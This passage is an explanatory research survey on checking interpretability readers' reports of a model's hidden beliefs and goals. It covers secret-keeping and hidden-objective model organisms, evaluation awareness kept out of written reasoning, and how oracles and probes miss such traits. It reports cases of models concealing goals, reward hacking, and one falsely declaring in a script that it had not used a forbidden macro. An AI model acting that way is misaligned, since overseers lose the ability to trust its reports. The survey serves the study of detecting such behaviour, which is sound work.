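Training an oracle on the model it will read can make it worse at reading that model, even though the training gives it practice with the model's activations. In the Taboo tests that Bersia and Gaintseva published in July 2026, the oracles trained on a model with the same secret did worst.

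They also trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on a model that hid only "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on one that hid only "moon" did the reverse. The blind spot is therefore specific to the word, and an oracle that reads one secret correctly may still miss another in the same activations.

Probes could still detect the word inside these oracles, so the information must be lost before the oracle answers. The word's probability fell sharply in the later layers. Bersia and Gaintseva restored more of that probability by switching off the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 than by switching it off in other layers. A confidence score might not have revealed the problem, because these oracles were often confident in some other word. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret,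 which were harder for all the oracles to read.

A likely explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret because it was in the background of every training example, whatever the right answer was, and so never helped the oracle find that answer. If so, an oracle could also learn to ignore a standing goal that leaves a trace in most of the model's activations.

A reader can sometimes detect a goal in the suspicious model even when the reader started from that model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues detected the reward-model goal in Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA that had started from that version of the model. But an NLA learns by reconstruction, so it may be less likely than other readers to ignore something that is always there.

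### Repairs

Bauer and colleagues tried to make oracles less vague and less likely to make things up by changing their training data. They replaced the LatentQA questions with questions based on a model's own reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a chain of thought in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. For the task of predicting nearby text, they replaced web text with the target model's own outputs, because predicting what the target model writes next should depend more on its state.

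AObench, a set of eleven tests, measures the effect. One test gives the oracle activations taken from identical words in different contexts and checks whether its answer changes. Others check whether it names the right subject, notices missing information or invents details. On a scale where guessing scores zero, the original training recipe scored 0.244. The new questions alone raised this to 0.310, and the model's own outputs alone raised it to 0.274. Combining both changes with activations from five layers and a stronger injection raised it to 0.435. The score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, but specificity rose only from 0.076 to 0.205.

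Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal, though they find the new oracle much easier to use. The oracles they trained on narrow tasks could match simple linear probes but never clearly beat them. In a single run, they also trained a model on the same objective but gave it the preceding text instead of activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this strong evidence. If the result holds up, oracles would still help to show where a model stores information, but someone monitoring the model's behaviour would learn little more from an oracle than from reading the transcript.

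*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the oracle's job between two models. The first reconstructs the source text from one activation without seeing the question. The second answers questions using only the reconstruction, so anyone can read the reconstruction to see what an answer was based on. The researchers improved the first model by sampling several reconstructions and training it to prefer those that preserved the gist, details, names and numbers.

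They tested this on 250 harmful requests and 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the results with those of three readers that answer directly, including an activation oracle.

| | Readers that answer directly | Text first |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the intent of a harmful request | 54% to 66% | 77% |
| Gave the patient's correct name | 1% to 9% | 3% |
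| Invented a name for the patient | 87% to 99% | 10% |
| Gave the patient's correct sex | 99% to 100% | 70% |

The text-first method almost stopped inventing names, but it rarely found the correct one. It scored 70% on the patient's sex, down from 96% before the preference training and the same as the second model scored with no information. The longer training also made the reconstructions more repetitive.

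This method makes text inversion an explicit goal. It would help someone who had an activation without the text behind it, but an investigator with a transcript already has the text. If the agent mistook a configuration file for a temporary one, a perfect reconstruction would include the file's name but not the mistake. The method may be more useful as a control. If the second model can answer a question from the reconstruction alone, an oracle's correct answer to it is weak evidence about the state of the model being studied.

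For NLAs, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones, as judged by a language model, in the last 50 training steps. The descriptions became substantially more accurate about the text, and clearly worse only at detecting concepts that the researchers had injected. When the researchers used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, since vague claims are seldom false.

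Training an NLA for longer in the ordinary way can make its descriptions less informative. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their test scores improved in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the technique behind a maths answer. The factuality reward doesn't solve this, because the judge can check only claims about the text.

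## How can a report be checked when the true belief is hidden?

Nobody can look up what the model believed, so a judge can't check a reader's claims about those beliefs the way they can check its claims about a text. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training doesn't guarantee that a reader that answers correctly where people can check it will also answer correctly where they can't.

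Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes the camera's video so far and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans lead to a reassuring video only because they tamper with the camera while a thief takes the diamond. A predictor that correctly predicts the fake video must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculation. The researchers call getting such information out "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

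The obvious method is to add a reporter, an extra output that draws on the predictor's calculation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train the reporter on plans so simple that they are sure of the answers, and hope that it will also be right about complicated plans. But training could produce either of two reporters:

- Direct translator: answer = what the predictor has worked out, put into human terms.
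- Human simulator: answer = what a person would conclude from the video and the plan.

People judge simple plans correctly, so on these plans the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers and have the same training loss. They disagree only about plans that would fool a person, which people can't label correctly. If people also mislabel 10 of 1,000 training examples, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990, so training favours the simulator.

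Models that describe activations carry a similar risk. A person could work out the labels for the 2025 activation oracle from the text around the activations, and the warm start for NLAs used Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking. Both kinds of model could learn to report what a person would conclude from the transcript. If a deleted file looked like clutter to that person, a model that had learned this would report that the agent thought it was clutter, even if the agent's activations represented something else.

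Requiring the answers to depend on the activations is not enough either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. A human simulator could get this reward by using the state as a random seed to pick among situations that a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers would change whenever the activations did, but would reveal nothing about what the predictor had inferred. A control that swaps the activations and checks only whether the answer changes would not detect this.

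To catch a human simulator, an investigator needs cases where the right answer is known and differs from what an onlooker would conclude. Researchers have created such cases by training known beliefs and goals into models.

### Models that keep secrets

In an early study, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, usually recovered the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one.

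Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained the first of the Taboo models discussed above and two other kinds of model that keep secrets. All three act on their secrets but deny or withhold them when asked. The researchers also tested whether each model had learned its secret, because failing to find a secret is a reader's error only if the model has learned it.

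| Model | Secret | Test of whether the model had learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold" | Give hints for any word it likes |
| User Gender | Whether the user is a man or a woman | Choose between two answers when the right one depends on the user's gender |
| Side Constraint | A coded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | Follow coded instructions that were not in its training data |

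On these tests, the models did about as well as ordinary models that had the secret stated in the prompt. The Taboo and User Gender models had to infer their secrets from training examples that never stated them, so a reader can't find either secret by recovering nearby text. The Side Constraint test is weaker in this respect because the instruction is in the prompt, written in a standard code called Base64, and the underlying model could already decode some of it.

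Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on all three. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On the hidden instructions it scored 59%, compared with 52%. It identified the user's gender 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The earlier methods had to be tuned to each task, while the oracle needed only one question.

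Plain prompting was still a strong baseline. A researcher can write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish the sentence. Cywiński and colleagues found that tricks of this kind revealed the gender and the hidden instructions more than 90% of the time, which was far better than the oracle did on hidden instructions. The tricks did badly on Taboo, where training had strongly suppressed one English word, but asking for the word in another language helped.

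Cywiński and colleagues also explain why methods that read activations struggled when the prompt demanded the secret outright. A model can refuse without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. The Taboo model's secret is a standing belief, and demanding it is a poor way to make it active. An investigator would do better to read activations when the model has to use the secret, such as when it is composing a hint.

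In one informal test on an ordinary model, Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to describe the film *Her* and found that 3 of its 14 details were wrong. The oracle flagged three details as doubtful, and two of them were wrong. Asking Qwen whether its statements were accurate worked about as well, so the researchers did not pursue the experiment further.

### Facts that are only in the weights

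Millicent Li and colleagues designed a test called PersonaQA to rule out text inversion. Their dataset was not public, so Karvonen and colleagues built their own version. They invented 100 people and gave each a country and five favourites, including a food, a sport and a board game. They then shuffled these facts among the people, so someone called Ahmed Hassan might come from Italy and like jollof rice and cricket. A reader that guesses from the name will usually be wrong. The target models learned the facts from 500 short biographies and interviews about each person.

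In the test, the target model's prompt is only "My name is Ahmed Hassan", and the oracle has to name his favourite food from the model's activations. The oracle was trained on the original model, before that model was trained on facts about any of these people. The scores given earlier, about 14% for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, are therefore evidence that an oracle can report something that is in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training. The readers in Li and colleagues' original test did not beat chance by a statistically significant margin.

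It isn't clear how high a score is possible. Even linear probes scored only 25% on a related dataset, and a model that has just read someone's name need not represent that person's favourite food. Oddly, on yes-or-no versions of the questions, the oracles for Llama and Qwen were more accurate than the target models themselves. An oracle can apparently find a fact in a form that the model fails to use when it answers. By the criterion of use, this counts against reporting the fact as a belief behind that answer.

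### A hidden goal

Goals are harder than facts to plant in a model and to grade. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on six models they had trained to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations before and after this training, then passed its answers to an AI agent that had to work out what the training had been about. The agent averaged 2 points out of 5, about the same as with an older method. A score of 2 meant the agent had identified the topic, such as finance, but had not noticed anything wrong with the advice. However, only one of the six models misbehaved much outside its topic, so higher scores may not have been possible.

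A more ambitious test uses the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tries to get high scores from its reward model. Samuel Marks and colleagues describe its training in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model first read documents about an invented paper listing 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they tell people to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. Four teams investigated it without knowing about the goal or the training, and three of them found the goal. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, adversarial prompts and searches of the training data.

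Later auditors relied heavily on the training data. An AI auditor could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one trained without the documents about the Oxford paper. The autoencoder may therefore have helped mostly by letting the auditor search for the incriminating text. In a real case, the cause of a bad goal might be very rare in the training data, or might not be traceable to any single document.

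Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an NLA for this model on generic text only. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the earlier work. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions across the reply, and found the habit described as a known bias of reward models. According to Anthropic, auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data found the underlying cause in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

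This is an improvement, but the auditor still failed about six times out of seven. The NLA also didn't help it find many more of the model's odd habits, and didn't help at all when the auditor could search only the early training text. In that condition, the auditor often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Auditors with access to all the training data did worse than those with only the early text, because they expected the problem to come from the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

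The result is harder to interpret because the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its verbalizer had also been trained on the Oxford documents. When it described chocolate as a reward-model bias, it could have been reading the activation or repeating what it had learned from them. The difference hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, since both come from the same training, but it matters to someone who wants to know what the model represented as it wrote the recipe. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on the documents, would help to separate the two explanations.

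The definition of success also favours beliefs over goals, because an auditor won by establishing that the model *knew* about its biases as a documented phenomenon. Someone could know everything in the Oxford paper without wanting to exploit the biases. Inferring the goal from the knowledge was safe in this case because Marks and colleagues had trained the model to exploit them, but the same inference about an unfamiliar model would need its own evidence.

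### A model that marks the tests it recognizes

A secret word or a hidden goal stays the same in every conversation, but many of the beliefs that explain decisions change. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes an attempt to plant such a belief. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop mentioning evaluations or the sign in its written reasoning. Anyone who knows what the sign means can check a reply for it to see whether the model treated that prompt as a test.

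The researchers checked whether the sign responds to the idea of evaluation by adding a statement to the system prompt.

| Source of the prompts | Sign appears, no statement | Told "this is an evaluation" | Told "this is not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

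The last column is the most convincing because exam questions keep their format when the model is told that they aren't a test, so the sign can't be a simple reflex to that format. But when the model isn't told whether it is being tested, it mostly responds to the format. Its signs tend to appear on prompts where the original Qwen remarks that something looks like a test question. They don't appear more often where Qwen suspects that someone is testing its intentions, the suspicion that matters most in safety tests. In simulated office work designed to tempt the model to misbehave, the sign almost never appeared, even when the system prompt stated that the work was an evaluation.

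The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model produced it, using methods built on the original Qwen, which had never learned the code. The best of 22 ways to read the Jacobian lens had a median AUROC of 0.717 across four sets of prompts. The best of ten probes reached 0.661 and the best oracle readout 0.632. On one of the four sets, all three scored close to chance. On another, the first word of the prompt predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so a method could score well there just by detecting how the prompt began.

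None of the methods was reliable, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues. Some of the misses may be due to timing. The best readings came from just before the model began to reason, but the sign shows only that it recognized a test at some point. The study did not include NLAs.

### Changing what the model should believe

Claude Opus 4.6 seems to recognize tests, although nobody planted that ability in it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, which asked two Claude models after each conversation whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet Opus 4.5 mentioned being evaluated without being asked in 11.0% of conversations, and Opus 4.6 did so in only 2.3%. Opus 4.6 may have recognized the tests during the conversations without saying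 so, or it may have worked out the answer only when asked.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to investigate whether Opus believed it was being tested. They couldn't compare the NLA's descriptions with what Opus believed, so they changed things that should make Opus more or less confident that it was being tested, and checked whether the descriptions changed to match. As described earlier, they counted a transcript as aware if a grader flagged any of 50 descriptions.

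The hardest part was getting the grader to distinguish mentions of a test from descriptions of the task. It counted "this is a safety evaluation context" as awareness, but not a remark that a question followed an Indian exam format. It also counted a reference to a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a well-known set of science questions for testing AI). Counting that reference is debatable, because a student can recognize an old exam question in a textbook without thinking that an exam is in progress. This matters most for the tests of ability, where the test's name sometimes appeared in the descriptions.

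The researchers first compared transcripts from seven tests of the model's conduct and nine tests of its abilities with transcripts from ordinary use. They used the 4% rate from the coding sessions mentioned earlier (2 flagged out of 50) as the noise floor. Ten of the sixteen tests had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never said that it was being tested. For instance, the method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, and 26% from SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability. With only 50 sessions, the true noise floor could be as high as about 14%. But the method flagged less than 1% of conversations from Claude's public website, which suggests that false alarms are rare in ordinary use.

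Test transcripts also look different from real ones, so a reader that recovered only the text might produce the same pattern. The researchers' other two manipulations partly deal with this.

**Steering.** The researchers recorded activations from two prompts that differed only in whether they said the model was being tested, and took the difference between the activations as a direction. Adding a little of this direction at every layer raised the measured awareness on all six tests, and subtracting it lowered the measure on all six. This happened even on two sets of exam questions where Opus never mentioned being tested. The test questions were the same each time, so their wording can't explain the change. But the researchers added the direction to the same activations that the NLA reads, so the NLA might report testing more often because it detects the added direction, whether or not Opus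 has become more suspicious.

For eleven of the tests, the researchers had Claude rewrite the user's message to sound more natural. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment in a lab and wanted help reading the result. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers did not edit the activations directly this time, but they did change the text, so text inversion is possible again.

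Each manipulation therefore has a flaw that another lacks. An NLA that only recovered the text would not respond to steering, and one that only detected the added direction would not respond to the rewritten prompts. The hypothesis that the NLA tracks Opus's suspicion explains the results by itself, while a sceptic would need to combine at least two other explanations.

The blackmail test is the main result that doesn't fit. In this test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it, and also that the engineer is having an affair. The NLA method detected suspicion of a test less often than Opus wrote about it, partly because the researchers sampled few tokens. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement didn't mention a test, so the NLA missed the right answer in one of the few places where it is visible in the text. A low measured rate is therefore poor evidence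 that a model doesn't suspect a test.

### Direction and calibration

The manipulations show that measured awareness tends to rise when Opus should be more suspicious and fall when it should be less. This supports using the measure to compare conditions, but it doesn't show how suspicious Opus is in any one of them.

The 16% for the destructive-coding test illustrates the problem. Suppose, for simplicity, that every transcript is alike and that each token has the same independent chance *q* of a description that the grader flags. Then

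1 − (1 − q)^50 = 0.16

which makes *q* about 0.35%. Had the researchers read 10 tokens from each transcript, they would have reported about 3%. With 200 tokens, they would have reported about 50%. Opus would have been equally suspicious in all three cases.

The share of transcripts also doesn't measure how strongly Opus believed it was being tested. Opus might have been certain in one run out of six, or it might have had a faint suspicion in every run that was only occasionally strong enough to appear in a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim that the measure is calibrated, and they recommend using it only to compare tests or conditions. Comparisons are safest within a single test where only one thing has changed. The share was 26% on SWE-bench Verified and 16% on the destructive-coding test, but it would be risky to conclude that Opus is more suspicious on SWE-bench Verified,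 since the descriptions can name SWE-bench and give the grader an easy cue.

To calibrate the measure, researchers would need cases where they know the model's credence. They could tell a model that a quarter of its conversations are tests and see what the NLA reports, but this would work only if the model believed them.

### Are planted traits like natural ones?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that prompts and training don't settle what a model believes. They discuss methods for detecting strategic deception, where a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to get something. To test such a method, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the labels depend on what the model believed and wanted.

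One of their examples resembles Lucie's loan. A team trained a model to summarize loan applications for a second copy of the model, which decided on them. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or training may have given it a habit of describing some people harshly, without any plan. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely. If a reader reported a goal of deceiving the monitor, nobody could yet tell whether the report was right, even though the team had designed the training.

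Prompts have a similar problem. In one test, researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and had the President ask about a security breach. Gemini lied, but it also wrote stage directions for its own posture and gaze. It probably took the prompt as a writing exercise, in which case it wasn't trying to fool anyone. In another experiment, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen so persistently that Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed its belief, which would mean it wasn't lying.

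Smith and colleagues had hoped to avoid these problems by training known beliefs into models. They concluded that researchers would still have to check whether a model had acquired the intended belief, using the same imperfect methods they would use on any other model. They cite a study by Stewart Slocum and colleagues in which training on synthetic documents didn't always produce a real belief, especially when the claim was implausible. Training a model to hide a belief makes checking even harder, because it removes much of the behaviour that would confirm the belief. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it says. The User Gender model, for example, denies knowing the user's gender but gives advice that depends on it.

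The same doubt applies to the model that caters to the biases of its reward model. It may add chocolate to recipes to get a high score. But it was also trained directly to add chocolate, so it could do so out of habit while separately remembering a paper about reward models. NLA descriptions that mention the bias just before the recipe show that the memory is active then, but not that it is why the model adds chocolate.

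How researchers plant a trait also affects how easy it is to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned the behaviour from documents describing it, others from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter form of training. An AI auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if one was right.

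The auditor found the behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Tools that use the model's internals, including an activation oracle, helped mainly on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. These tools made little difference on average on models that had learned from demonstrations. Under the stricter training, tools that had helped on easier models often made the auditor do worse. The model that marks tests may be unusually easy to read because it first learned its code from documents describing it.

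Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate hints without helping the auditor. Sometimes the auditor hardly used the tool, couldn't pick out the useful hints, or failed to turn them into the right guess. A low success rate in an audit is therefore partly due to how well the auditor uses its tools.

Narrow training can also make secrets artificially easy to find. In an early version of their work, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and User Gender models on little besides the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret in general, so methods that read activations did unrealistically well on Taboo. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated text. They warn, however, that a secret that arises naturally, over many stages of training, may be spread more widely through the network and be harder to read. Planted secrets could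 also be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers deliberately train models to hide them under questioning. A model with a natural goal may have had no such training and might reveal the goal as soon as someone asks.

The alternative is to study cases that nobody planned. During tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a training episode in which the model had to complete a programming task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to the script declaring that it had not. Smith and colleagues think the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what the agent asserts, and both are visible in the script. The NLA's descriptions added a motive by calling the line a trick to mislead whatever was grading the task.

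That motive is plausible, but the model may instead have learned that such declarations tend to earn reward, without representing a grader it could mislead. Smith and colleagues suggest a way to tell the difference, using the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the whine is probably just a habit. An investigator could similarly tell Mythos Preview that the grader searches every script for macros and ignores any declarations. If the model still added the line, habit would be the better explanation, and the NLA's account of the motive would probably be wrong.

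## What can causal interventions show about a reported belief or goal?

Telling Mythos Preview that its grader ignores declarations could change several of its beliefs at once. A causal intervention is in principle more precise, because it leaves the text unchanged and changes the activations that supposedly represent one belief.

### Copying an activation from one run to another

Activation patching compares two inputs that differ in one detail. Suppose that, according to a report, the lender's model refused Lucie because of her missed payment. The researcher measures the refusal as the model's score for "refuse" minus its score for "approve", and runs the model three times.

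1. In the clean run, the model reads Lucie's real application, which includes the line "missed payments: 1". Software records the activations. The result is 4.0, so the model refuses.
2. In the corrupted run, the line reads "missed payments: 0" and everything else stays the same. The result is −1.0, so the model approves.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the altered application again, but at one layer and one token the software swaps in the activation from the clean run. The remaining layers carry on from there. The result is 2.5.

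The usual measure of the effect is

effect = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 1.0) ÷ (4.0 + 1.0) = 0.7

An effect of 1 means the copied activation fully restored the refusal, and 0 means it did nothing. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that values outside this range are possible. Effects measured at different layers can also add up to more than 1. If the information about the missed payment passes through two layers in turn, patching either one might restore 0.7 of the gap.

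Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, patched GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Copying the clean output of one attention head (a part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens) had an effect of 1.02. Copying another head's clean output had a strongly negative effect, making the right name less likely.

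Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one, as in Lucie's example, tests whether the activation is sufficient to bring the refusal back. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes these two tests. If Lucie's large debts would have led to a refusal anyway, copying the "no missed payments" activation into the run on her real application doesn't change the decision. But copying her "missed payment" activation into the run on an applicant with neither problem produces a refusal. A researcher who tested only for necessity would wrongly drop the missed payment from the report.

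### Ablation, steering and gradient estimates

Ablation removes information instead of replacing it. The researcher can set a whole activation to zero or to its average value, or remove only the part that lies along one direction *v* of length 1:

h' = h − (h · v) v

If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), ablation leaves (0, 4). Suppose *v* is the direction that seems to mark a file as a record of the agent's actions. If the agent stops deleting the file after the ablation, something along *v* was necessary for the deletion. Steering instead adds α · *v* to the activation. If an agent that was going to leave a file alone now deletes it, adding more of *v* was sufficient to cause the deletion.

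Patching every activation in turn takes a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, using a gradient, which describes how fast the final score would change if each number in an activation changed slightly. *Conversations* (2025) gives the calculation:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient in the corrupted run

If the two activations differ by (0.5, −0.2) and the gradient is (6, 1), the estimated change in the score is 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8. In Lucie's case, the patch changed the score by 3.5. The gradient only describes the effect of small changes, so the estimate can be far off when the activations differ a lot. The estimate is best used to choose which activations to actually patch.

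An attribution graph applies similar estimates to features, the components that a sparse autoencoder or similar tool finds in the activations. Arrows show how much each feature seems to have contributed to later features and to the output. In the earlier Dallas example, the graph shows a Texas feature contributing to the answer "Austin". As Šekrst and Geld point out, that graph describes a replacement model, a more readable network trained to imitate the original, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Researchers tested the hypothesis by replacing the Texas feature with a California one in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento", as expected.

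Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to check their NLA's account of the rigged calculator. Claude had reported the right answer, 491, although the tool returned 492. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that answer. In the graph, features for "ends with 91" were active while Claude was still reading the problem. Both this early answer and the tool's result contributed to the final answer, but the early answer contributed more.

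The graph supports the NLA's account of how Claude arrived at 491, but it is less informative about why Claude didn't mention the discrepancy. The system prompt had told Claude that users couldn't see tool outputs and had instructed it to report results accurately, so Claude's silence might reflect the first statement, a habit or a wish to conceal something. The graph also doesn't test the researchers' conclusion that Claude hadn't planned to deceive, which they based only on the NLA's descriptions.

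### Editing a description to steer the model

An NLA's descriptions can be used to intervene on a model, because the NLA's reconstructor converts text into activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried this on a rhyme. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's descriptions already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line.

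The researchers took one description and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed an activation from each version and subtracted the original reconstruction from the edited one. Calling this difference Δ, they changed Claude's activation *h* at the line break to

h' = h + α · |h| · Δ / |Δ|

where α sets the size of the edit relative to the activation. Once α reached 0.5, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier researchers had found the rhyme planning, so the NLA for Opus may have read the wrong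 layer.

The rhyme is weak evidence of a plan. The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the steering may have made Claude more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had been planning.

The researchers' other experiment, based on a setup by Nitishinskaya and Schoen, avoids this problem. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. The system prompt contained one line of code that defined a reward of 0.2 for an even number and nothing for an odd one. Without that line, Claude always gave an odd number. With it, Claude almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. According to the NLA's descriptions, even numbers earned a reward, this might be an alignment test, and Claude was still considering both kinds of number.

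Descriptions of the activation at the symbol that closes the line of code were clearest about the reward. The researchers generated five descriptions there and edited each to state that Claude would be penalized for even numbers. They reconstructed activations from both versions, averaged the five differences, and added the result to Claude's activation at that one symbol. They repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions. Claude gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when the researchers added a random vector. It always answered with a number.

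This is better evidence than the rhyme because the edit replaced only "reward" with "penalty" and didn't name the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief that Claude held before it chose a number. The random vector shows that not every disturbance brings the odd numbers back. But "penalty" could also have made Claude more cautious, which might lead it to do what the user asked. A useful control would have the user ask for an *even* number while the code still rewards even ones. Some of Claude's answers should then become odd if the edit makes it believe that even numbers are penalized, but they should stay even if the edit makes it more obedient.

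The behaviour is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt and the size of the reward both affected how often Claude gave even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment shows that editing a description can change a decision in the predicted direction, not that Claude generally cares about rewards.

Šekrst and Geld suggest using the same technique on individual claims. Suppose a description of the agent that deleted a file includes the words "to hide what it did". A researcher can replace only those words with "to save space" and reconstruct both versions. If the two reconstructions are the same, the NLA's score doesn't support the claim about hiding. If they differ, the researcher can steer the agent with the difference between them and see whether it still deletes the file when the disk has plenty of room.

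### Information that is readable but unused

A probe or a reader can find information in an activation that plays no part in the decision. Lucie's district is in her application, so a probe can probably recover it from the activations whether or not the model cares where she lives. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves that such cases are possible. A readout can recover a property M from a network's activations even though, for any two values m₁ and m₂,

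P(output | do(M = m₁)) = P(output | do(M = m₂))

Here "do" means setting the property to that value rather than finding cases that already have it. If changing the district inside the model never changes the decision, the district isn't a reason for it, no matter how accurately the probe detects the district.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested which components of an existing truth probe a model used. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance alone would give fewer than one.

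They then ablated equal numbers of features from three groups. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. But removing the probe-only features changed the *probe's* output more than removing the shared ones did, so a probe can rely heavily on features that hardly affect the answer.

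The gap between the groups is smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers chose the shared features partly because the answer was sensitive to them, so their larger effect is unsurprising. When they chose the features using half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. The probe-only features still mattered much more than random ones. The ablations also didn't make Gemma honest. In one test, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only 4 changed the other way, so removing the shared features mostly made the model less likely to answer "true", whether or not the statement was true.

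*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) summarizes a similar result about logical validity from *When Decodability Is Not Enough* (Sudheendra and Srivastava, September 2026). Probes could tell almost perfectly whether an argument was valid, even when the model's own judgements were close to chance. Steering along the probes' directions had only weak effects, which were not specific compared with those of random directions. A reader that reported "the model believes this argument is valid" would be describing something the model wasn't using to answer.

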